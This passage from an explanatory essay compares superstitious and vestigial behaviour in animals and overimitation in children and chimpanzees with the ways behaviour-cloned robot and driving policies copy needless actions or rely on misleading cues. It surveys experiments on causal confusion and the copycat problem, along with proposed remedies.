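Gomes-Ng and colleagues read this as support for Killeen. If pigeons mistakenly credited themselves whenever they could not tell what had caused an event, this should have been their more common error after food, and it was not. But an unbiased pigeon could still make many false attributions. Food is the event that matters in Skinner's experiment, and a bird that guesses at chance takes credit for about half of the meals it did not cause.

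It is also unclear how much the answers reveal about learning. The bird answered only after it had eaten, and eating may disrupt its memory of what came before or turn it away from the keys it had to choose between. A habit could grow stronger when food arrives even if the bird can't report the cause three seconds later. The two experiments show that a pigeon can detect the effects of its own actions under good conditions and that payoffs shift its answers, but it is still unsettled whether either finding explains the rituals in Skinner's cage.

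### When a false association pays

Killeen found that birds favor the answer with the larger reward, which raises the possibility that evolution produced a similar bias. In *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, Foster and Kokko (2009) worked out when natural selection favors treating one event as a sign of another.

Consider an animal that hears a rustle in the grass. With probability $p$ the rustle comes from a predator. Fleeing costs $c$ every time and brings a benefit $b$ if the predator is there. Fleeing pays on average when

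$$p\,b > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If escaping a predator benefits an animal 100 times as much as running harms it, the animal should run from any rustle with more than a 1% chance of being a predator. When the chance is 2%, an average of 98 out of every 100 runs are unnecessary. Such errors are most common when the true association between a cue and an event is weak to moderate, because a strong association is seldom wrong and a very weak one isn't worth acting on.

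Like the driver's mirror check, those flights have a use, because the animal cannot tell the empty rustles from the dangerous one. Most of the flights still look superstitious to someone who can see that the grass is empty.

Foster and Kokko then consider events that have no connection to the outcome. Suppose half of all rustles come from the grass, where a predator causes 5% of them, and half from the treetops, where a predator never does. An animal that can't distinguish the sounds faces a 2.5% chance of danger overall. If $c/b$ is 1%, it does best to run from both, although running from the treetops never saves it. An animal that could hear the difference would run only from rustles in the grass. False associations are therefore favored when the animal can't separate them from true ones and the true ones are valuable enough to make responding to the whole group worthwhile.

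The condition shows that superstition can persist under natural selection, but it doesn't show that selection produced any particular ritual. In an Inside Science report on a related evolutionary study, the biologist Kevin Abbott suggests that a ritual might instead work as a placebo, strengthen social bonds, or be left over from traits that were useful in an earlier environment, "sort of like cognitive wisdom teeth".

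### How an unused behavior decays

Natural selection preserves a behavior while animals that perform it leave more offspring. For behaviors that have lost this benefit, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, distinguish between *relaxed selection*, where the behavior no longer affects how many offspring an animal leaves, and *reversed selection*, where animals that don't perform it leave more.

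In a simple model, a behavior disappears much faster if it reduces the number of offspring than if it doesn't affect reproduction. The model treats the behavior as a single inherited switch that is either on or off. If the behavior doesn't affect reproduction, only mutation removes it. If mutation turns the switch off in one newborn out of 100,000 and never turns it back on, on average 99% of the population will still have the behavior after 1,000 generations, and half will have it after about 70,000. If the behavior instead reduces the number of offspring by 1%, and one animal in a thousand already lacks it at the start, selection multiplies the odds of having it by 0.99 in each generation. After 100 generations 99.7% still have it, but after 1,000 only 4% do.

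A habit's disadvantage has a similar role in reward training with a penalty, and both evolution and this training struggle to remove a habit that is nearly universal. Père David's deer still groom in a pattern suited to removing ticks after about 800 years in captivity, where ticks are supposedly absent or rare. The whole species descends from 18 animals, and Rayner and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck may have left too little genetic variation for the grooming to disappear. Mutation can eventually produce a deer that grooms less, but the reward-training formula has no equivalent of mutation.

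In insects and other arthropods that have switched to asexual reproduction, courtship and mating behavior tends to persist longer in males than in females. The rare males contribute few or no offspring, so selection has little or no effect on their behavior. A female that still spends energy on mating has fewer offspring, so selection acts against the behavior in females.

Animals can quickly lose needless caution when it puts them at a disadvantage. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* (2020) found that animals rapidly lost fear-related traits when people domesticated them or when they moved into towns. Among domesticated species, herbivores lost these traits faster than omnivores or carnivores, perhaps because grazing takes so long that any interruption is harmful. Rayner and colleagues describe an even faster case in water fleas, which researchers hatched from eggs that had lain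 dormant in lake sediment. Six of ten genetic lines from a period with many fish changed their response to light when they detected chemical traces of fish. Among lines from ten years after that period, only one in ten did.

### Squirrels without snakes, crickets without song

California ground squirrels throw dirt at snakes and can tell dangerous species from harmless ones. Some populations have lived without their ancestral snake predators for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years, but they still show all the anti-snake behaviors to some degree. These squirrels are even wary of sticks that look like snakes. Their resistance to venom declined much faster. The body has to build and maintain it all the time, while a reaction to snakes uses almost no resources where no snakes trigger it.

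That explanation treats the behavior as nearly neutral, but other predators may also help maintain it. According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* (2023), kangaroos and wallabies that lost all their predators seem to have lost their defenses rapidly, while those that lost only one or two predators kept most of their defenses. If a squirrel uses the same watchfulness against hawks and snakes, predation by hawks will preserve part of its response to snakes.

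The frequency of a behavior is also a poor guide to how much an animal needs it. *Physiological Stress Integrates Resistance to Rattlesnake Venom* (2020) reports that squirrels from places with many rattlesnakes signal less with their tails at the snakes, and approach them more hesitantly, than squirrels from places with few.

Male oceanic field crickets in Hawaii perform a behavior that has become useless within living memory. They sang by rubbing their wings together, until a parasitic fly that finds its hosts by sound made singing dangerous. Several separate mutations then changed the wings so that they no longer produce the song. The males still rub them, and in one form the effort has not declined in at least 50 generations, although the movement uses energy and attracts no mate by sound. Fifty generations is a short time for selection, but Rayner and colleagues also note that the nerve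 circuits that drive the wings overlap with circuits for other behavior. Changing the wing was the easier way to silence the song, because a mutation that stopped the rubbing might disable something the cricket needs.

Rattlesnakes on the island of Santa Catalina in the Gulf of California have likewise lost their working rattles but still shake their tails. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (2024) found no reduction in how often they do this, although the researchers had expected one, partly because local people had reported it.

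A useless behavior can become useful again. Village weavers, African birds that throw foreign eggs out of their nests, kept this habit for at least a century on Hispaniola, where no cuckoos laid eggs in their nests. In the late twentieth century, cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, arrived on the island. The habit may have helped the weavers resist them, although cowbird eggs look so different from weaver eggs that the weavers might not have needed any special skill to spot them.

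### Wrong histories

Each of these labels depends on a claim about the past, and some of those claims are weak. Pronghorn run far faster than any predator in North America today. The biologist John Byers argued that their speed and much of their behavior are adaptations to predators that died out long ago, but Rayner and colleagues call this argument controversial. Researchers cannot bring back the extinct predators to test it, and pronghorn still use their speed to outrun wolves.

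The absence of a behavior is just as ambiguous. *From tameness to wariness* (2017) reports that a lizard native to the Balearic island of Menorca did not react to the scent of snakes. Its ancestors may have lost the ability, or they may never have had it.

A behavior that looks vestigial can turn out to be useful, as with the migration of baleen whales. The whales travel thousands of kilometers between feeding and wintering grounds. One proposal held that the habit dates from a time when the ocean basins were smaller and the trip was short, but more recent evidence indicates that the journey helps whales conserve energy. Rayner and colleagues recommend calling a behavior vestigial only after confirming that it is ancestral, using family trees or historical records, and that it brings no benefit now.

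### Where the comparison with imitation breaks down

Copying errors accumulate in a neutral trait because nothing corrects them, so a useless tap would slowly erode in a population of squirrels. Behavior cloning preserves the tap because its loss is lowest when the policy taps exactly as often as the demonstrator. If the policy's rate strays above or below the demonstrator's 80%, further training on the demonstrations pushes it back. In evolutionary terms, the tap is under constant selection even though it does nothing to open the box.

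An outdated trait can fade faster when it burdens the animal more. Venom resistance faded in the squirrels sooner than dirt-throwing did, and needless fear disappears quickly where it interrupts feeding. Imitation training doesn't take such burdens into account. A clone preserves a ten-second ritual as faithfully as a half-second one if both appear equally often in the recordings and the network can learn both. The evolutionary cases therefore can't predict which useless actions a cloned policy will keep. They are more useful for predicting what happens if training continues without the demonstrations.

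The process would be closer to inheritance if each robot learned only from its predecessor, copying exactly the tapping rate it saw in 50 runs. Chance differences would then build up, because no robot would return to the original recordings. The expected value of $p(1-p)$, which measures how far the tapping rate $p$ is from 0 or 1, would fall by a fiftieth with each generation and halve in about 34 generations. As with drift in reward training, about 80% of chains would end up always tapping and the rest would never tap. One-way mutation would instead eventually remove the habit from all of them.

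An individual animal also keeps learning. Skinner's pigeon nearly stopped its ritual hopping after more than 10,000 hops without food, whereas a policy whose training has ended will still tap on its ten-thousandth box. People can keep a useless habit going too, by copying one another. In *Behavior and illusions* (2018), superstitious behavior faded or was short-lived in participants who worked alone, but it lasted when newcomers picked it up from others.

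## Needless copying by children, adults and apes

A child who watches an adult open a box will often repeat the whole demonstration, including steps that visibly do nothing. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. It resembles the useless actions of a cloned policy more closely than a pigeon's rituals do, because both start with a demonstrator. Psychologists still disagree about why people overimitate, so it is unclear whether the resemblance extends to the causes.

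### The same steps on two boxes

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a door. The demonstrator removed the bolt and pushed a metal stick into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. She then opened the door and used the stick to pull a reward out of the front hole. None of her actions on the top helped her get the reward. Observers could see the barrier stop the stick only in the clear box. In both boxes the reward was inside an opaque tube, so observers could not use the sight of it as a guide.

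Twelve young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and sixteen children aged three and four worked with both boxes. On each box they saw three demonstrations before their first attempt and one more before each of the next two. Horner and Whiten measured the share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. The medians were:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
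| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

In this research, *imitation* means copying the demonstrator's actions, and *emulation* means reproducing the result by any means that works. The chimpanzees imitated when they could not see what the stick did and emulated when they could. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. The children imitated with both boxes. Behavior cloning is imitation in this sense because its loss compares actions, not results.

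Tennie (2010) objects that poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so the demonstration may have taught them only where to poke. The door partly answers this objection, because it could either lift or slide and the chimpanzees tended to open it the way they had seen. But opening the door was a necessary step, so the experiment is weak evidence that apes ever copy the form of a useless action.

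The children copied the useless steps even when the experimenter tried to reduce social pressure, an obvious explanation for their behavior. In a pilot study, children had told her they thought the game was about copying her. For the main experiment she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them.

### Warning children about silly steps

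Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children not to copy needless steps. An experimenter opened familiar containers in front of three- to five-year-olds, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who identified these steps as silly. He then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects, again with a useless step, and left the room. The children performed that step far more often than others who had received the same training but had not watched him open the objects. Those who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

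After the children had received a prize and believed the study was over, the experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked them to check whether an assistant had put the toys back inside. The useless steps did not become significantly rarer on two of the three objects. They did on the third, but were still four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration.

The experimenter warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They still copied, at rates not significantly different from those of unwarned children. Only about 15 children worked with each object, so the test could have missed a modest reduction.

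Lyons and colleagues built an object in two halves, with the useless step on one half and the necessary step on the other. Children copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves than when the halves stood apart. With the halves apart, they performed it about as rarely as children who had seen no demonstration.

The children also reproduced what happened to the object without copying every detail of the adult's movement. One useless step was turning a wire cage, which the experimenter sometimes did using an awkward handle on top. Of the children who saw this and copied the turn, 78% found an easier grip. A cloned policy would learn the awkward grip along with the turn.

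### Visitors who did not know they were in an experiment

For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues placed a clear box like Horner and Whiten's among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor waited until a real visitor was nearby, performed the useless and useful steps once, and laughed at the note she took out. She then reset the box and walked away. Of 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps. The median visitor in each age group (younger children, older children and adults) copied all of them. Of 121 visitors who had seen no demonstration, only 18 performed any.

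The results cover only people who retrieved the note, not those who gave up. Some adults reached the box before the researcher could begin, and she moved them to the comparison group, which may have given that group more people inclined to work things out alone. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 84% and 15%.

Adults can also drop useless steps quickly. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) showed 31 students four demonstrations, three with five useless steps and one without them. The students then performed about three of the five on average. When an experimenter casually asked them to check whether a second box contained a reward for the next participant, they performed almost none.

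Unlike the zoo visitors, these students had seen the short method and had already opened a box. But they had copied useless steps on the first box even after seeing the short method. Some of that copying was probably an attempt to do what the experiment seemed to call for.

### Copying an action and calling it silly

Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple objects with no mechanism that children could misunderstand. In one task the demonstrator unfastened a box, tapped the top twice with a finger, lifted the lid and took out a toy duck. The tapping was similar to that in the robot example. An experimenter then asked each child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. The 94 children, aged five to eight, each completed five such tasks.

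Children who watched a live demonstrator copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. In the live group, 70% copied the tap on the duck's box, compared with 31% in the video group. Older children copied more than younger ones, but only after live demonstrations.

The children then rated the actions on a scale from sensible to silly. They generally rated the useless actions as sillier than the necessary ones. The difference was larger for useless actions they had copied than for those they had left out, though this result was barely statistically significant. The children gave their ratings after handling the objects, so some may have noticed only while handling them that the tap did nothing. Even so, few eight-year-olds are likely to have thought a finger tap unlocked the box.

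### Three explanations

Lyons and colleagues argue that overimitation comes from a mistaken causal belief: children who see an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically assume that each step is necessary. The experiment with the object in two halves is the best evidence for this, because a child who only wanted to please the adult, or who simply liked copying, would have had as much reason to copy when the halves stood apart. The ratings collected by Marsh and colleagues are the hardest result to explain this way, because the children copied actions that they themselves called silly.

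On a *social* account, children know that the step is unnecessary but copy it to be like the demonstrator, or because they think it is how the task should be done. Such a motive explains why a live demonstrator influenced children so much more than a video did, even with objects that gave them nothing to work out. It can also explain why preschoolers in some experiments protested when a puppet skipped the useless steps and still got the reward. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that a norm applies to everyone, so a child who believes in one should see skipping a step as a mistake no matter who does it. Whiten and colleagues note, however, that the warm-up in one of these experiments had already encouraged children to correct the puppet.

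The zoo study is the hardest result for social accounts to explain. The model was a stranger who taught nothing and had left the box, and one person doing something once is little evidence of a custom. Another result also goes against a norm-based explanation. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, expected children to copy a useless step more faithfully after seeing two people coordinate to perform it, because coordination suggests a convention. The 101 children copied at similar rates after one-person and two-person demonstrations.

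Copying everything may instead be a sensible default when a mechanism is hidden. A learner who can't tell which steps matter can most safely repeat them all and drop some later. The chimpanzees fit this explanation best, since they used the top hole of the opaque box and largely ignored it once they could see inside. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, found something similar in 131 nine- and ten-year-olds. Children who had first tried and failed to fish a sticker out of a bottle on their own were more likely to copy a useless step from a video they then watched. Copying was also more common when one tool served for both the useless and the useful step, but the two versions also had different useless steps, so the tool may not have been the reason.

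This explanation is weakest for children who already know a shorter way. Speidel and colleagues (2020) showed preschoolers how to open a puzzle box in two steps, and the children did so. They then watched a four-step version that included useless steps and copied those too, even though they had just opened the box without them.

These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may change with age. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs may dominate before age five and social motives afterward. That would reconcile their ratings with the results of Lyons and colleagues. But the two teams also used very different objects, and no experiment here has compared both age groups on both kinds of object.

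### Do infants consider the demonstrator's reasons?

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported more selective copying. A woman switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. Most infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, but few did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers proposed that infants consider why a demonstrator acts as she does. They would assume that a woman with free hands had some reason to use her head, but that a woman holding a blanket had no choice, so infants whose own hands were free had no reason to copy her.

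This is known as *rational imitation*. A robot that reasoned this way could leave out whatever the demonstrator did only because of a constraint the robot doesn't share. For example, it could skip a human operator's pause to judge the alignment of a part.

*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, with 71% of infants copying when the woman's hands were free and 29% when they were full. In an added group, she wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up. Her hands were just as full during the demonstration, and the infants had had longer to notice, yet 73% copied. Beisert and colleagues concluded that the blanket's sudden appearance in the original version had distracted infants from the head touch. When they used red smiley faces to distract infants from a demonstrator whose hands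 were free, copying fell to 53%, but with groups of 14 and 15 infants the drop was not statistically significant.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports a later test that also found no significant difference. In the first 20 seconds, 10 of 20 infants copied a demonstrator whose hands were covered, and 4 of 10 copied one whose hands were visible. These studies are small, but the warm-up result is hard to explain by infants' reasoning about the woman's constraints. If Beisert and colleagues are right, the blanket was an irrelevant input that affected whether infants copied an odd action. The head touch was needless too, since every infant in their study also touched the lamp by hand.

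### Which explanations fit a clone

The behavior cloning loss does not reward pleasing the demonstrator or following a custom, so social accounts cannot explain why cloning preserves a needless tap. A policy built on a language model may have absorbed human conventions from text, but cloning would preserve the tap without them. The closest human parallel is the pilot study in which children thought the game was about copying, because the cloning loss rewards only matching the demonstrator's actions.

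A clone could contain something like a mistaken causal belief, particularly if it was also trained to predict the results of actions. But a network that correctly represented the tap as useless would still minimize its loss by tapping as often as the demonstrator, much as children tapped the duck's box and then called the tap silly. A copied tap is therefore not evidence that the policy contains such a belief. Making the box transparent would not remove the tap if the demonstrator tapped the transparent box too.

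Copying everything is a reasonable way to begin when nobody can specify which movements matter, and engineers may choose cloning for that reason. But children and adults can later drop steps, whereas cloning has no later stage that checks which steps were needed.

The difference is clearest when demonstrations vary. Science News' *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats* describes an experiment in which children watched four adults get a sticker out of a box. Some of the adults first opened a door that led nowhere. McGuigan and colleagues likewise varied how many of their demonstrations contained the five useless steps. The table compares both results with a clone that has learned the frequencies of the demonstrators' actions exactly and samples its own actions from them.

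| Demonstrations with useless steps | Clone: runs with the steps | Adults: average share of the steps performed | Children: share who copied on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 74% | nearly all |
| Three in four | 75% | 56% | about 40% |
| Half | 50% | 20% | not tested |

McGuigan and colleagues think that adults follow the majority, which would explain why their copying fell sharply when the demonstrations were evenly split. But most of the children didn't open the useless door, even though three of the four adults they watched did, and the share who opened it fell by nearly half on later tries. The one adult who skipped the door and still got the sticker had shown that it was unnecessary. A policy trained with the cloning loss would treat that demonstration as a quarter of the data and still open the door in three runs out of four.

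## Policies trained on misleading cues

In the experiments with children and adults, the demonstrations included useless steps. A clone can also fail when the demonstrations contain none, because training has linked a sensible action to the wrong input. This failure is called causal confusion, and researchers usually study it by adding a misleading cue to the training data and measuring how much worse the policy performs.

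### More information, worse driving

In the brake-light example, de Haan and colleagues compare two identical networks trained to imitate a human driver. One receives the dashboard and relies on its brake light instead of the pedestrian, while the other never receives the dashboard. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but the network with more information drives worse. The researchers treat this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

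They explain it with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. An arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's action, but none runs from the light to the action. The light still predicts the action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. If the driver was already braking, the light is on now and the driver is probably still braking. In symbols, the observation $X^t$ and the action $A^t$ share a history,

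$$Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}].$$

The driver's actions produce this history in the recordings, but the clone's own actions produce it in a rollout, so the light no longer indicates what a good driver would do. Testing the clone on fresh recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because a person was driving in those too.

### Planting the previous action

To show that this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues trained clones to drive a car out of a valley (MountainCar), move a one-legged robot (Hopper) and play three Atari games. In each task, one clone received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small white number in a corner of the screen. A comparison clone received random noise or the unaltered screen instead. Both clones had the same kind of network and learned from the same demonstrations.

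The comparison clones approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones that also received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did, even though they predicted the expert's actions almost without error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action made better predictions on these recordings than the comparison clone but played worse.

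The same symptom can appear when nobody has planted a misleading cue. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained policies with and without the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove only 54% as far as the other policy and averaged more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The number of collisions varied widely, and the experiment does not establish which part of the history misled the policy.

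The planted cue allows a firmer conclusion because the two clones differed only in the extra input, so that input caused the fall in score. Relying on a misleading cue can therefore harm a cloned policy. But the experimenters chose a cue they knew was closely correlated with the next action, so their results can't show how often ordinary data contain such a cue, or how often a network would rely on it. To estimate these frequencies, researchers have to disturb the inputs of policies trained on ordinary recordings, as some have done with vision-language-action models.

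Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, used scenery rather than an action as the misleading cue. A simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes sat in the same places in every training demonstration. The policy completed the transfer in 89% of runs with those cubes present, but in only 23% without them. Even without them, it touched the red cube in 87% of runs, so most failures came later, in lifting the cube or handing it over.

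This is weaker evidence of causal confusion than the planted action. The six cubes never changed during training, so their presence could not predict one action better than another. The policy clearly depended on irrelevant scenery, but the unfamiliar image may have disrupted it even if it had learned no misleading correlation.

### Searching for the real causes

The recordings alone may not reveal which input is misleading. In MountainCar, the two inputs that determined the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, while the planted misleading input carried 0.65, more than one of the real causes. Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three carried less than 0.03 bits, so a standard algorithm for finding causes would have identified none of them as a cause.

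De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network to work with every possible set of inputs, then test the sets by acting. A mask $G$ contains a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each input it may not. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks, each standing for one possible causal graph. The policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The network $f$ thus receives the permitted inputs along with the mask itself. Training draws a new random mask for each example.

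If the only inputs are the pedestrian and the brake light, there are four masks. A policy that uses only the light never starts to brake, and one that uses neither input acts the same way on every road. A policy that uses both may hold the brake too long. The policy that uses only the pedestrian drives best, and a few test drives would show this even though another policy may predict the recordings better.

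Trying every mask becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which gives about a billion masks. They assumed that each input adds a fixed amount to a mask's score, so they had to estimate only 30 weights and a constant from the runs. The chosen mask kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the planted number.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the real causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. GAIL, a method that trains a policy until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well in Hopper. GAIL did about equally well with and without the planted action, presumably because it compares the policy's own rollouts with the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert for the right action in situations where the masks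 disagreed. This worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

The search needs either a score or an available expert, so recordings alone are not enough. It also works best when each input represents one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the remedy only in settings simpler than real driving.

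Chen and colleagues adapted the search to the two-armed robot, with a mask over 153,600 image features. Without the six cubes, success rose from 23% to 82%. A randomly chosen mask reached 48%, so some of the gain came from training with masks rather than from finding the right one. Training on new demonstrations that varied the number, position and color of the extra cubes raised success to 91% when every number from one to six was equally common. Varying an irrelevant object is a simple remedy if someone already suspects that object and can record more demonstrations.

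### How a stopped car stays stopped

In the copycat problem, the misleading input is the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car at a red light. Suppose a camera records ten frames per second while the driver brakes for ten seconds and then drives for ten. A rule that always repeats the previous action makes one mistake in 199 predictions, at the moment the car starts. If the driver takes a second to react, a rule that accelerates whenever the light is green makes ten mistakes, so repeating the previous action predicts the recording more accurately.

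A driving policy can copy the previous action without receiving it directly. If the policy sees the last two frames and they are identical, the car is standing still, which in the recording almost always means that the driver was braking and continued to brake. The policy therefore brakes, which keeps the car still, so the next two frames are also identical and the policy brakes again, even if the traffic light has turned green.

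In this recording, the driver kept braking after 99 of the 100 braking frames. A clone that learned only this pattern and sampled its actions would wait ten seconds on average before starting, whatever the color of the light. If it always took the most likely action, it would never start, and the same would be true if it had learned from any other long pause.

Wen and colleagues expected clones to copy their own past actions too much wherever consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from what it observes. They tested this on six simulated robots, giving each clone the positions of its joints in the last two frames but not their speeds. They trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. If a clone copies itself too much, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. For a simulated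 humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never began to move. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending.

Their remedy trains a second network as an adversary. Part of the policy compresses the two frames into a summary, from which the rest of the policy chooses an action. The adversary tries to recover the previous action from the summary, and training penalizes the policy when the adversary succeeds. But good consecutive actions are often similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove information that the next one needs. Wen and colleagues therefore show the adversary the correct next action, which means that the penalty applies only to what the summary reveals beyond it. They also limit how much information the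 summary can hold. The average rewards were:

| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, because a single frame doesn't show how fast a joint is moving. Copying reduced the benefit of the extra frame but usually did not cancel it. The remedy helped in every task, though the humanoid's reward remained far below its expert's. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement for policies that work from images.

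### One past, several destinations

Most recordings contain only one continuation of each past, so a test on them can't separate a planner that responds to the road from one that extends its previous path. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tried to separate the two with recordings of real traffic. They took 3,888 scenes, kept the first second of driving and added other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This gave about 9,096 combinations of a scene and a destination. They then ran an imitation-trained planner in simulation:

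| Planner and destinations | Reached | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original destinations | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, expanded set | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, expanded set, using the predicted path nearest the destination | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation plus reward training, expanded set | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

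Zhou and colleagues call the comparison between 51% and 21% unfair. The planner predicts six likely paths and follows the most probable one, without taking the destination into account. It reached about 1,980 of the original destinations and 1,870 in the expanded set, which includes the original ones. The additional 5,200 destinations therefore seem to have added almost no successes, as one would expect from any planner that ignores the destination, even one that copied the human drivers perfectly.

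The fairer figure is 31%, from a planner that follows whichever of its six paths ends nearest the destination. Even this figure does not measure copying cleanly, because no human driver showed that the new destinations could be reached in the time allowed. "Stuck" also covers every car that did not arrive, collide or leave the road, including cars that drove safely to the wrong place.

Reward training raised the rate to 50%, but some of the gain probably came from giving the planner the destination as an input and rewarding it for getting closer. The combined rate of collisions and road departures rose from about 25% to 49%, so many of the cars that no longer got stuck crashed or left the road instead.

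### Too much reliance on the past, or too little

If copying is the problem, a policy should improve when it retains less about its past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that newer policies needed the opposite. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and compared its error on demonstrations with its error on the policy's rollouts:

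$$r = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{demonstrations}}}{\epsilon_{\text{rollouts}}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable from its previous actions than the demonstrator's are. Older policies that output a single predicted action scored above 1, as the copycat problem implies. Diffusion Policies scored far below 1, often by a factor of 10 to 100. A low ratio doesn't prove that these policies fail because they lose track of their past, since jerky movement from any cause would also make actions hard to predict.

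Torne and colleagues' remedy is past-token prediction, which trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so that it has to retain the past ones. They tested it on four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops. Policies without a history succeeded in 15% of runs on average. Adding a history alone brought success close to zero on three of the four tasks, while adding both a history and past-token prediction raised the average to 70%.

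In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead blame the demonstrations' thin coverage of possible histories. If a robot could be in any of ten distinguishable situations each second, there would be a trillion possible 12-second histories, and a few hundred demonstrations would cover almost none of them. Demonstrators also make few mistakes, so the data contain few examples of what to do after one.

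Their main test was a simulated robot that entered a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed in every run. The robot had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed, and the researchers trained a classifier to read this count from the policy's internal features. The policy predicted actions in groups called *action chunks*. With chunks of 10 actions, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on rollouts as on demonstrations, compared with 2.9 times for chunks of 50. A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did better when it executed only 10 before predicting again, so the gain came at least partly from what the network learned rather than from making predictions less often.

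Training the policy to predict the count itself, which is exactly the information the task requires, improved its predictions on unseen demonstrations. On rollouts, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, barely better than guessing among seven counts, and the share of buttons pressed in the correct order fell from 56% to 19%. Performance dropped because the network learned to read the count in a way that worked only for histories like the demonstrators'. This is strong evidence that extra training targets cannot make up for missing data, though it comes from a single task.

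Thin coverage is compatible with causal confusion, because a cue can keep misleading a policy as long as the data contain too few runs in which the cue is wrong. Sobol Mark and colleagues propose Big Picture Policies, which reduce the number of possible histories. A pretrained image-and-text model selects a few important past frames, such as the moment a drawer opened, and the policy receives only those and the current view. On four real-robot tasks, this method averaged 54%, compared with 32% for past-token prediction, 13% for an ordinary history and 14% for no history. On one task, a policy with an ordinary history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, as expected if thin coverage was the problem.

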